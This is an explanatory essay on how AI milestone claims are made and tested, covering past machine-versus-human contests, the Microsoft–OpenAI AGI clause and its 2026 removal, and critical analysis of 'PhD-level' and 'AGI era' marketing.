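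The main difference was in the tests. The rules of chess and Go were fixed long before either company built a machine, so neither could change what counted as winning. Each opponent was a famous player with good reason to expose the machine's weaknesses in public, while Watson for Oncology's assessors were mostly IBM staff or paying customers. The rules also determined who had won, whereas a Turing test relies on a judge to decide whether a reply seems human.

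A public match also makes a company's claim more credible, because the company risks losing in public. IBM had already done so in 1996, when Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue by four points to two.

IBM's basic claim in 1997 was that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, the world champion, in a match under normal rules, and it had. Kasparov suspected that humans had helped the machine during the second game, and IBM turned down a rematch. Six games are also too few to establish which player was stronger. These are fair objections to the broader claim that Deep Blue was better at chess than any human. Later programs became so strong that machines are now clearly better at chess than any human.

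### From the result to the name

Even when the larger claim failed, the narrow result was usually true. Ten judges mistook Goostman for a boy, Watson won the quiz, and Microsoft's raters found no significant difference between machine and human translations. People exaggerated these results by calling them "passed the Turing test", "a revolution in cancer care" and "human parity". Watson is a partial exception, because IBM's sales staff also misdescribed what the product did. The claims about Deep Blue and AlphaGo held up largely because "beat the champion" only describes the result. An OpenAI executive made the same kind of exaggeration in October 2025, when he announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although the model had found the solutions in existing papers.

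It helps to estimate two likelihood ratios, one for the result and one for the broader claim attached to it. The *Jeopardy!* broadcast was overwhelming evidence that Watson could win at *Jeopardy!*. But IBM could have built a quiz champion whether or not its methods would work on cancer, so the win was hardly any evidence that they would.

Sceptics made the opposite mistake when they took a failed claim as a sign that the milestone was far away. Many had good reason for doubt, since broken promises had contributed to earlier AI winters, when funding collapsed. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London was right to dispute the claim that Goostman had passed the Turing test in 2014. But anyone who concluded that no machine would pass a proper version of the test for several decades had been proved wrong by 2025. The change was fast at the end. Jones and Bergen cite three-party tests of older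 language models in which interrogators spotted the machine more than 90% of the time. Lee Sedol was also overconfident when he predicted that he would easily win his match with AlphaGo.

Goostman's failure under scrutiny was good evidence about that program but very little about language models. Goostman dated from 2001 and relied on a character its developers had written, while language models learn from huge amounts of text and work completely differently.

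## What did the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI do, and why was it dropped?

Some of Microsoft's most valuable rights in its partnership with OpenAI lasted only until OpenAI reached AGI. This limit, usually called the AGI clause, could make the date AGI was declared worth billions of dollars. The companies have published summaries of their agreements but not the full contracts, so some versions of the clause are known only from press reports.

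### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

The first version of the clause is public. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. AGI itself fell outside the arrangement. The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to world-expert level, and master more fields than any one human. OpenAI's Charter instead describes AGI in terms of economically valuable work. A system that knew more law, chemistry and medicine than any specialist but couldn't lay bricks or nurse a patient might count as AGI under the announcement but not under the Charter.

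OpenAI could have kept its newer systems to itself by declaring AGI early, whereas a later declaration would have given Microsoft more to sell. But the vague definition of AGI probably mattered little at the time. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", so it could withhold a system without calling it AGI. OpenAI also had good reason to avoid a dispute over the definition because it needed Microsoft's money and computers.

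### The $100 billion definition

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in OpenAI in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The 2023 terms are known only from press reports. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit requirement as an addition to a test much like the Charter's.

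The reported wording refers to the ability to earn $100 billion in profit, though people often shorten it to "AGI means $100 billion in profit". OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so a test based on money already earned would have put AGI many years away. OpenAI could have met a test based on ability sooner, but only if somebody accepted a forecast of what its systems would earn.

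The profit test protected Microsoft from an early declaration. OpenAI still stood to gain by declaring AGI as soon as it could, but it would have had to show that its investors could expect their full return. The test also made AGI depend on market conditions as well as ability. If OpenAI had built a system that could do nearly every office job, and three rivals had released equally good ones within a month, competition might have pushed prices so low that nobody made much profit. OpenAI's system would then not have counted as AGI under the contract.

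It isn't clear how much Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI had declared AGI. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If so, Microsoft would have lost less from a declaration before then than popular accounts of the clause suggest.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, revealed more about the financial terms. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that gave a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, or about seven times as much. From 2025, the target would rise by 20% a year, on top of inflation adjustments, until Microsoft received it. Musk's lawyer pointed out that the 20% increases alone would more than double the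 target in less than four years.

The $92 billion target is consistent with the reported $100 billion for all the early investors. If the definition of AGI followed what investors were owed, the profit needed for AGI would also have risen by roughly a fifth each year. This is an inference, because the wording of the clause doesn't seem to have come out at the trial, where the reported testimony was about payments and control. For example, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told jurors that the agreements gave his company broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026).

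### The unpublished paper on levels

The clause may also have affected what OpenAI published. In July 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale of progress towards AGI. The levels ran from chatbots through "reasoners", "agents" and "innovators" to systems that could do the work of a whole organisation. The Decoder, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that OpenAI was close to reaching the second level and planned to share the scale more widely.

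In 2025, press accounts described an unpublished internal paper on these levels and suggested that OpenAI had held it back partly because of the clause. TMCnet reported that the paper was central to delicate negotiations with Microsoft, which would lose exclusive rights to future models if OpenAI's board formally declared AGI.

OpenAI may have hesitated to publish a scale that put its best model at level two of five because Microsoft could have cited the paper to dispute a declaration of AGI a year later. A vague definition would have left OpenAI freer to choose when to make that declaration.

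TMCnet's account is second-hand, and there is little evidence about motive. Companies leave many internal papers unpublished because the work is weak or the researchers move on to other work. OpenAI might easily have shelved this one even without a Microsoft contract, so the fact that it wasn't published is only weak evidence that the clause led to suppression.

### The agreement of October 2025

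In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI, and the two companies published the main terms of a final agreement on 28 October. The agreement introduced an independent expert panel, so a declaration of AGI by OpenAI was no longer enough.

Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its systems, would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. This loss would be limited because "research" did not include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running models. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

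Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20%, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*. If OpenAI had revenue of $40 billion a year, it would owe Microsoft $8 billion of it, so each year's delay in verifying AGI would have meant another $8 billion going from OpenAI to Microsoft.

OpenAI would have saved $8 billion a year, but about $2.2 billion of that would have belonged indirectly to Microsoft through its 27% stake in OpenAI. Microsoft's net loss would therefore have been about $5.8 billion a year before tax.

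Microsoft also had something to gain from an early declaration of AGI. The agreement let it pursue AGI on its own, but limited the computing power it could use if it relied on OpenAI's technology before a declaration. Those limits were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so Microsoft probably cared more about the revenue.

The published terms differed on what counted as the trigger. The revenue share lasted until the panel "verifies AGI", the computing limits applied before AGI was "declared", and Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". If OpenAI had declared AGI in January and the panel had taken a year to agree, it would have been unclear from the summary whether Microsoft still had exclusive rights in June, though the contract may have settled this.

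| Version | What outsiders know it from | Who gained from an early declaration | Who gained from a late one |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Public announcement | OpenAI, which could keep newer systems to itself | Microsoft, which would have more to sell |
| 2023 | Press reports of investor documents | OpenAI, once its systems could earn about $100 billion | Microsoft |
| 28 October 2025 | Public summary | OpenAI, once the panel agreed | Microsoft, apart from the computing limits |
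| 27 February 2026 | Public statement that nothing had changed | As in October | As in October |
| 27 April 2026 | Public summary | Neither, under the published terms | Neither, under the published terms |

### What the panel did and didn't fix

The panel addressed the most obvious problem, which was that OpenAI gained from declaring AGI early. Having someone else check a declaration gave Microsoft some protection and gave OpenAI a way to make a self-interested claim more believable.

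But the panel could only guard against exaggerated claims of AGI. Under the published terms, it acted only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and neither Microsoft nor the panel could start the process. If OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid new regulation, the panel would have had nothing to verify. This gap may not have worried Microsoft, since it kept its share of the revenue in the meantime. It would matter much more to a government that wanted to use the panel's verdict as a warning.

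The companies never said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. The companies' summary also left out how the members would be appointed, how sure they had to be and whether either side could appeal. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint statement of February 2026 referred to a "contractual definition of AGI", but they didn't publish it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel would have judged the systems' abilities, their profits or both.

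The standard of proof could have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft by billions of dollars. Suppose the experts were 60% confident in 2027 that OpenAI had built AGI, and 95% confident in 2029. A panel that only had to find AGI more likely than not would have verified it in 2027, while one that needed near certainty would have waited until 2029. At $8 billion a year, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft another $16 billion for those two years.

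Financial markets have long had to settle similar disputes. In a credit default swap, one party pays another if a named borrower defaults, so somebody has to decide whether a default has happened. For much of this market, committees decide under public rules from ISDA, the trade association for derivatives, and their votes are also public. Up to ten dealers and five investment firms vote, and an 80% majority can settle most questions. If the committee can't reach the majority it needs, the question can go to outside reviewers.

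The weakness of these committees is that their members trade in the same market and may hold swaps whose value depends on their decision. A review of the committees, which ISDA published in 2024, dealt with these conflicts of interest. A panel of independent experts looks less exposed to them, though many of the people best qualified to judge an AI system have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to do business with one. Only a summary described the panel as independent, and without names or rules on conflicts, nobody outside could check whether it was.

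The swap committees also have an easier job. A missed bond payment is documented, and the contracts list the events that count as default. The committees decide many cases, so traders can study their earlier decisions and complain about inconsistent ones. The AGI panel might have met only once, to apply a secret definition to a system that only OpenAI fully understood.

The panel might still have decided well, and the full contract may have contained careful rules. But until the companies published those rules, the public had little reason to trust the panel's verdict much more than OpenAI's own announcement.

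### Why both companies gave up the clause

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced an investment of up to $50 billion from Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Microsoft's. OpenAI and Microsoft stated the same day that the news did not change the terms of their partnership "in any way" (OpenAI, 2026), but they rewrote those terms two months later.

The clause seems to have been dropped because of the cloud business. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wanted to offer AI products on Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft feared this would break their existing contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the Amazon deal but didn't take legal action.

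Under the April agreement, OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, but the payments were now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The public summary doesn't mention the AGI clause, but Foley and The Decoder agree with Willison that it is gone. They are very likely right, because payments that don't depend on technological progress can't stop when OpenAI reaches AGI.

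The Information reported that the cap is $38 billion, though Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, or a little under five years at $40 billion a year, assuming earlier payments don't count towards it. An accountant can check a date and a sum of money, but not whether a company has achieved AGI.

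OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early in return for the cap and the freedom to sell on other clouds, both of which would help if it went public. It had already warned prospective investors that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. A company that wants to go public would not want to tell shareholders that a large part of its costs depends on how a panel of unnamed experts interprets a secret definition.

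Microsoft gave up exclusive rights that OpenAI was already trying to work around. It secured payments through 2030 even if OpenAI built AGI in 2027. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models, a share The Information had put at 20 percent. Microsoft had a lot to lose from a long fight, because Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. David Berry, an analyst she quotes, said Microsoft was also reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic.

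This bargain is very weak evidence of whether either company thought AGI was close. If OpenAI had expected AGI within a year, it would have wanted a lot in return for giving up the clause, and perhaps the cap and the freedom to use other clouds were what it got. But two companies that thought AGI was decades away would also have had good reason to remove a vague term that could lead to a lawsuit. The clause was gone by the time OpenAI announced the "AGI era" that September, so the announcement had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

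### Did Amazon's money depend on AGI?

Two days before Amazon's investment in OpenAI became public, The Information reported that the deal might include a new AGI trigger. Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing, according to CNA's *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. The companies were still negotiating, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report.

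The final deal confirmed the amounts and the listing condition. Amazon announced that the $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* found in Amazon's filings that either a listing by OpenAI or a "Mandatory Funding Event" could force Amazon to pay. Amazon would have five business days after a Mandatory Funding Event to buy all the remaining shares in the deal, but the definition of that event was withheld from the filing.

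Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the hidden event wasn't AGI. But The Information had described payments that would start when AGI was reached, so his remark doesn't rule out AGI as the event. It does fit well with OpenAI's decision to drop the Microsoft clause soon afterwards.

If the hidden milestone was AGI, OpenAI had another reason to declare it early, because it would have gained the right to demand $35 billion in cash from Amazon within a week. Amazon would have received shares in exchange, so OpenAI wouldn't have become $35 billion richer. But OpenAI had enormous computing bills and would have valued quick access to that cash, especially if other investors had become nervous.

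Amazon had paid the full amount by the beginning of August 2026, although OpenAI hadn't listed. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion after the end of June, and that Amazon's filing didn't name the milestones behind the payments. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed to list, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Under the terms GeekWire describes, however, the listing condition would not have required Amazon to pay until after OpenAI made that filing public.

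The payments don't show that AGI was secretly declared, because Amazon could also buy the remaining shares whenever it wanted. The two instalments look more like voluntary purchases than a forced one, since the hidden event would have required Amazon to buy everything within five business days. A single forced purchase could still fit if those five days spanned the end of June, or if the companies had changed the terms.

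## What do "PhD-level" and "AGI" mean when a company uses them to sell a product?

Once Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause, OpenAI could use "AGI" as loosely as it already used "PhD-level". Neither term has an agreed threshold, so buyers interpret them using what they know about people. A manager who hears that a model is "PhD-level" may well imagine a colleague who can spend months on an unsolved problem and produce something worth publishing.

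### How "PhD-level" lost its qualification

In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told an audience at Dartmouth College that GPT-3 was at the level of a toddler and GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-school student. She expected "PhD intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years.

OpenAI had a test result to support the comparison with PhDs by September 2024, when it launched o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It reported that o1 scored about 78% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while experts with PhDs scored about 70%. It also fairly cautioned that o1 wasn't more capable than a PhD in every respect, only better at some problems that a person with a PhD should be able to solve.

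In March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI executives had told investors about plans to sell agents at $2,000 a month for well-paid office workers, $10,000 for software development and $20,000 for "PhD-level" research. The top price comes to $240,000 a year, which makes sense only if the customer compares the software with a salary. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged developers $50 per million output tokens, so $20,000 would have bought 400 million tokens.

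At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman dropped Murati's qualifier "specific tasks" and said that talking to the model was like talking to a PhD-level expert in anything. He compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student, placing both a few school years higher than Murati had, although neither model had changed since her talk.

### What GPQA measures

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote questions in their own field. Another expert in the field tried each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then attempted the question with unrestricted web access.

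The experts got 65% right, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised. The non-experts got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would have scored 25%, since each question has four options. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that best separated the two groups, broadly those that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

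The phrase "PhD-level" had some basis. Specialist training helps people answer these questions, and intelligent outsiders mostly can't answer them even with a search engine.

But the score no longer distinguishes between leading models. OpenAI reports 96.0% for Astra, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 94.6% for its own previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 92.6% and 93.7% for three Claude models from Anthropic. One question is worth half a percentage point, so Astra's lead over Gemini is about a question and a half.

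The same models perform very differently on longer work. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks that a model carries out on a computer, OpenAI reports 64.6% for Astra and 22.4% for Sol. A buyer who had compared them by GPQA would have thought them nearly identical, which suggests that GPQA scores are a poor measure of how well a model does a researcher's job.

GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers. It doesn't test whether someone can choose a research question, as a doctoral student must. It also doesn't test the judgment a student needs when a project fails. She might spend four months on a promising effect in her data, discover that a badly calibrated instrument caused it, and have to decide whether any of the work is worth saving.

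The test also gives models no credit for admitting that they don't know an answer. A model that guesses on ten questions it can't answer will get two or three right on average, while one that says it doesn't know gets none. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives a more useful figure from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, which measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra and 92% for its predecessor, Sol. The firm usually calculates this rate by taking the questions a model didn't answer correctly and counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it didn't know. If it did so here, Astra is much better than Sol at recognising its limits, but it still gives a wrong answer about half the time when it doesn't know the right one.

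Part of the appeal of "PhD-level" may come from an old idea that intelligence means knowing many facts. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova points out that people admired such knowledge more before encyclopedias and the internet made facts easy to find. GPQA requires reasoning as well as recall, but training on most of the scientific literature gives a system an advantage on the test that it wouldn't have in a laboratory.

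### The GPT-5 launch and Hassabis's objection

OpenAI sold GPT-5 as an expert in everything, but the launch went badly. In OpenAI's presentation, one chart had a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%, which Altman later called a "mega chart screwup". Users soon found that GPT-5 would insist "blueberry" contains three b's. Altman said GPT-5 had seemed much less intelligent on its first day because of a fault in the software that chose which version of the model answered each request.

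We can learn little about GPT-5 from the charts, since OpenAI's staff were responsible for what they showed. The spelling mistake matters more, even though its cause is mundane. Language models process text in chunks instead of single letters. People assume that anyone who can do graduate chemistry can count the letters in a word, because every chemist they have met can. Calling software "PhD-level" encourages customers to make the same assumption about it and not check its work on easy tasks.

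Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made this objection in September 2025, when he called it "nonsense" to describe current systems as PhD intelligences. He said they had some PhD-level abilities, but not across the board, and could still make simple maths mistakes if someone phrased the question the wrong way. Hassabis had a commercial reason to criticize a competitor's product. But Google sold chatbots with the same weakness, so his criticism applied to its products too, which makes it more credible than an ordinary attack on a rival.

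Models have improved a great deal since he gave his examples, but they are still uneven in the way he described. Astra scores 96% on GPQA and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete multi-step business workflows.

### The "AGI era" announcement

Brockman's line about the AGI era was deliberate. He had already said "we're into the AGI era now" before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once imagined AGI arriving at a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened that way.

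At the briefing on 3 September 2026, Brockman suggested with varying confidence that AGI had arrived. He said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He thought people might look back in a few years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there", according to Constantin. He also remarked that the contractual trigger was gone and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in the account that Siegler quotes.

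Together, these remarks are almost impossible to prove wrong, because Brockman gave no definition of AGI and no test for it, and he allowed that the milestone might belong to a different model. Constantin's headline, that Brockman "says AGI has arrived", is a reasonable summary of "I think we're there" but leaves out all of his hedges.

OpenAI was more careful in writing. Its launch page calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but never claims that it is AGI. In *AI is now superior to humans*, Goldstuck noted the difference and observed that "AGI" appears on the page only in the name of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The omission was probably deliberate, because Brockman told Stratechery that his team spends a lot of time thinking about how to present its work. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a written promise it couldn't support, or perhaps Brockman was giving a personal opinion,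 as he said, and the company had no official view. Either way, OpenAI got AGI headlines without making the claim on the page where it sells the product.

Altman had been more dismissive of the term two days earlier. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". He said this on the podcast Sources, whose page for the episode, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, lists reaching AGI among its subjects. But he used the term himself when promoting Astra to important customers. At a preview for them, he predicted that it would be the first model to invent new things that mattered, and called that "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

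When Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, he was praising a model trained on Nvidia's own processors. Brockman shared the post and wrote that OpenAI "could not do it without close partners". That summer, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, Huang had dismissed talk of the singularity (the point at which AI improves faster than people can follow) as speculation. The two positions are compatible, and they suit a chip supplier, which benefits if customers are impressed by AI and regulators aren't alarmed by it.

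### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, answered Huang within hours. He said that Huang had given no evidence or definition, which felt like "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Business Today (2026) reports that Marcus set out ten requirements for AGI and thought Astra met one or two of them.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched every human cognitive ability. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which it fails. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized OpenAI's other definition of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. She argues that nobody can say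 Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument is a stronger objection to Brockman's confidence than to his conclusion.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark OpenAI advertised most heavily, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It stood to benefit from a famous result on its own test, which makes its restraint more credible.

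Critics can change their definition of AGI too, and *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the analyst firm Forrester, accuses Marcus of doing so. In 2025 he had helped write a definition that compared AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability. Forrester complains that when Huang made his claim, Marcus switched to the ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair. Marcus made the bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in 2024, so he didn't invent the requirements to make Astra fail. But they include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, which few well-educated adults could do.

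### Astra against four published definitions

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares Astra with a long list of proposed tests and finds that none is generally accepted. The table uses four definitions with different requirements. The verdicts are judgements based on public evidence, and most of the scores come from OpenAI.

| Definition | Evidence in favour | Evidence against, or missing | Verdict |
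|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; large gains in office automation | 41.4% on AutomationBench; a lower ranking than Sol on a test of workplace tasks | Not shown |
| OpenAI's Microsoft announcement, 2019: masters a field to world-expert level, and more fields than any one human | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems; finds unknown flaws in well-protected software | No comparable evidence for most other fields | Arguable in two fields |
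| Google DeepMind's "Competent" level, 2023: at least as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults across enough tasks | Plausible but untested |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024: at least eight of ten tasks | Learns unfamiliar games; has turned a long proof into a form that a computer can check | No prize-worthy book or film script | No |

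The Charter's definition is the most relevant, since OpenAI wrote it and still publishes it. Live Science reports that Astra fell well below Sol in the rankings on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations. A ranking compares models with one another, so this doesn't prove that Astra does worse than people. The AutomationBench score of 41.4% is also hard to compare with human performance, because OpenAI gives no human figure beside it. The score would be impressive if experienced office staff scored 35% under the same rules, but poor if they scored 90%.

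The best defense of Brockman starts with generality. Earlier agents needed a special connection to each program, and many programs don't offer one. A model that uses a screen, mouse and keyboard can in principle work in any software that a person can, so a travel agent's booking system and an engineer's design package become the same kind of problem. Brockman had wanted such a system since 2015.

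Astra also did well on tasks it couldn't have prepared for in detail. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test requires an agent to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out how it behaves, find the goal and plan how to reach it. Even with the standard harness, Astra scored far higher than Sol.

Lack of memory used to be a strong objection to calling a model AGI. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under the 2025 definition that Marcus helped to write. Brockman answers that a model can do much of what people expected from memory by keeping notes and reading them later, and that it doesn't matter whether the information is stored in the model or in a file. That seems right for a week-long task, but it is less convincing for skills that people learn by practice and can't write down.

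If ability arrives bit by bit, "era" is more accurate than "achieved". A defender could add that someone from 2015 who watched Astra fill in a tax return and help improve a theorem about prime numbers would probably have called it AGI.

The case against is that a general worker has to be dependable as well as versatile. Astra completed 59.3% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and its overall score on Artificial Analysis's index was no higher than Sol's. If a firm hands over a hundred jobs and gets sixty back done properly, it still needs someone who can do the work to find out which sixty. The appeal to someone from 2015 could also be made for earlier systems. DeepMind's researchers put ChatGPT at the lowest of their AGI levels in 2023, so on a lenient enough reading the AGI era began three years before Brockman welcomed reporters to it.

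Astra plausibly falls in the middle of DeepMind's scale. The public evidence doesn't show it meets OpenAI's definition, and Brockman didn't say it did.

### Before and after April 2026

Did OpenAI talk about AGI differently once no money depended on it? Its executives' public remarks give a rough answer.

While the clause was in force, Altman tended to come close to claiming AGI and then back away. Late in 2024, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less, which gave Heath the headline *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. A few weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman wrote that it hadn't and told fans to cut their expectations by "100x" (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025, within days of selling GPT-5 as an expert in anything, he answered a CNBC question about the model by saying that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio,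 2025). On a later podcast, he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central.

The closest thing to a declaration in this period was Altman's statement in a Forbes profile that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he took it back. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes him explaining that he meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that real AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs.

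After the amendment, the claims grew bolder and nobody withdrew them. In July 2026, Altman called AGI very close and put GPT-5.6 near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* reports that he also said "We are now, like, in the singularity" that month. At the Astra briefing that followed, Brockman also used the word "spiritual" but kept the claim that went with it.

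This fits the idea that the clause had made OpenAI cautious. The 2025 terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, but a declaration would have set it against Microsoft, its most important backer, whose lawyers could have quoted any loose remark in a dispute. OpenAI therefore had good reason to avoid casual claims and wait to declare AGI until it could win. Casual claims followed once the clause was gone, when they no longer carried that risk and a formal declaration would have gained OpenAI nothing.

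However, one contract change at one company can't prove cause. The models improved a lot over the same months, so an honest executive would have sounded more confident in September than in January under any contract. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares and competing with Anthropic for customers. Altman's contempt for the term hardly changed between August 2025 and September 2026.

As a rough comparison, people with no such clause were making bold claims too. In March 2026, a month before the amendment, Huang first said that AGI had been achieved. In May, Hassabis, who had called "PhD intelligences" nonsense, said that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, according to Știrile ProTV. This suggests that better models, or a more excited market, explain much of the boldness. If the clause had survived, Brockman might have said much the same thing in September, perhaps in more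 careful wording.

### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. In a couple of years, the word moved from philosophy books to the names of companies and their AI teams. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team later that year.

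"AGI" was losing its appeal by then. Fortune (2025) described a retreat from the term that August, when Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, and both the researcher Andrew Ng and the White House adviser David Sacks called AGI overhyped. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the industry uses "AGI" to inspire the awe that "AI" inspired before marketers overused it. They also think that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of whoever is trying to build it. The second charge is too sweeping, since academics with nothing to sell have also proposed definitions. The first explains the change of vocabulary well, because a company that has told customers AGI is here needs another word for what investors are paying it to build next.

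A company can also make a large claim safely by putting it in a name. Meta can run a superintelligence laboratory for ten years without achieving superintelligence, and nobody can accuse it of making a false statement, because the name describes an ambition.

The boldest declarations since October 2026 have used the new word, "superintelligence". On 20 November, a researcher at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't say which model had reached that level or offer specific evidence in the post. Musk owns a competitor of Anthropic, so he wasn't advertising his own model, though talk of superintelligence helps anyone raising money for AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer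 of modern AI and a critic of language models, replied that we still have no car that can drive itself everywhere, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk hadn't said whether he meant every human ability or only intellectual work, and LeCun's reply is a good answer only to the first claim.

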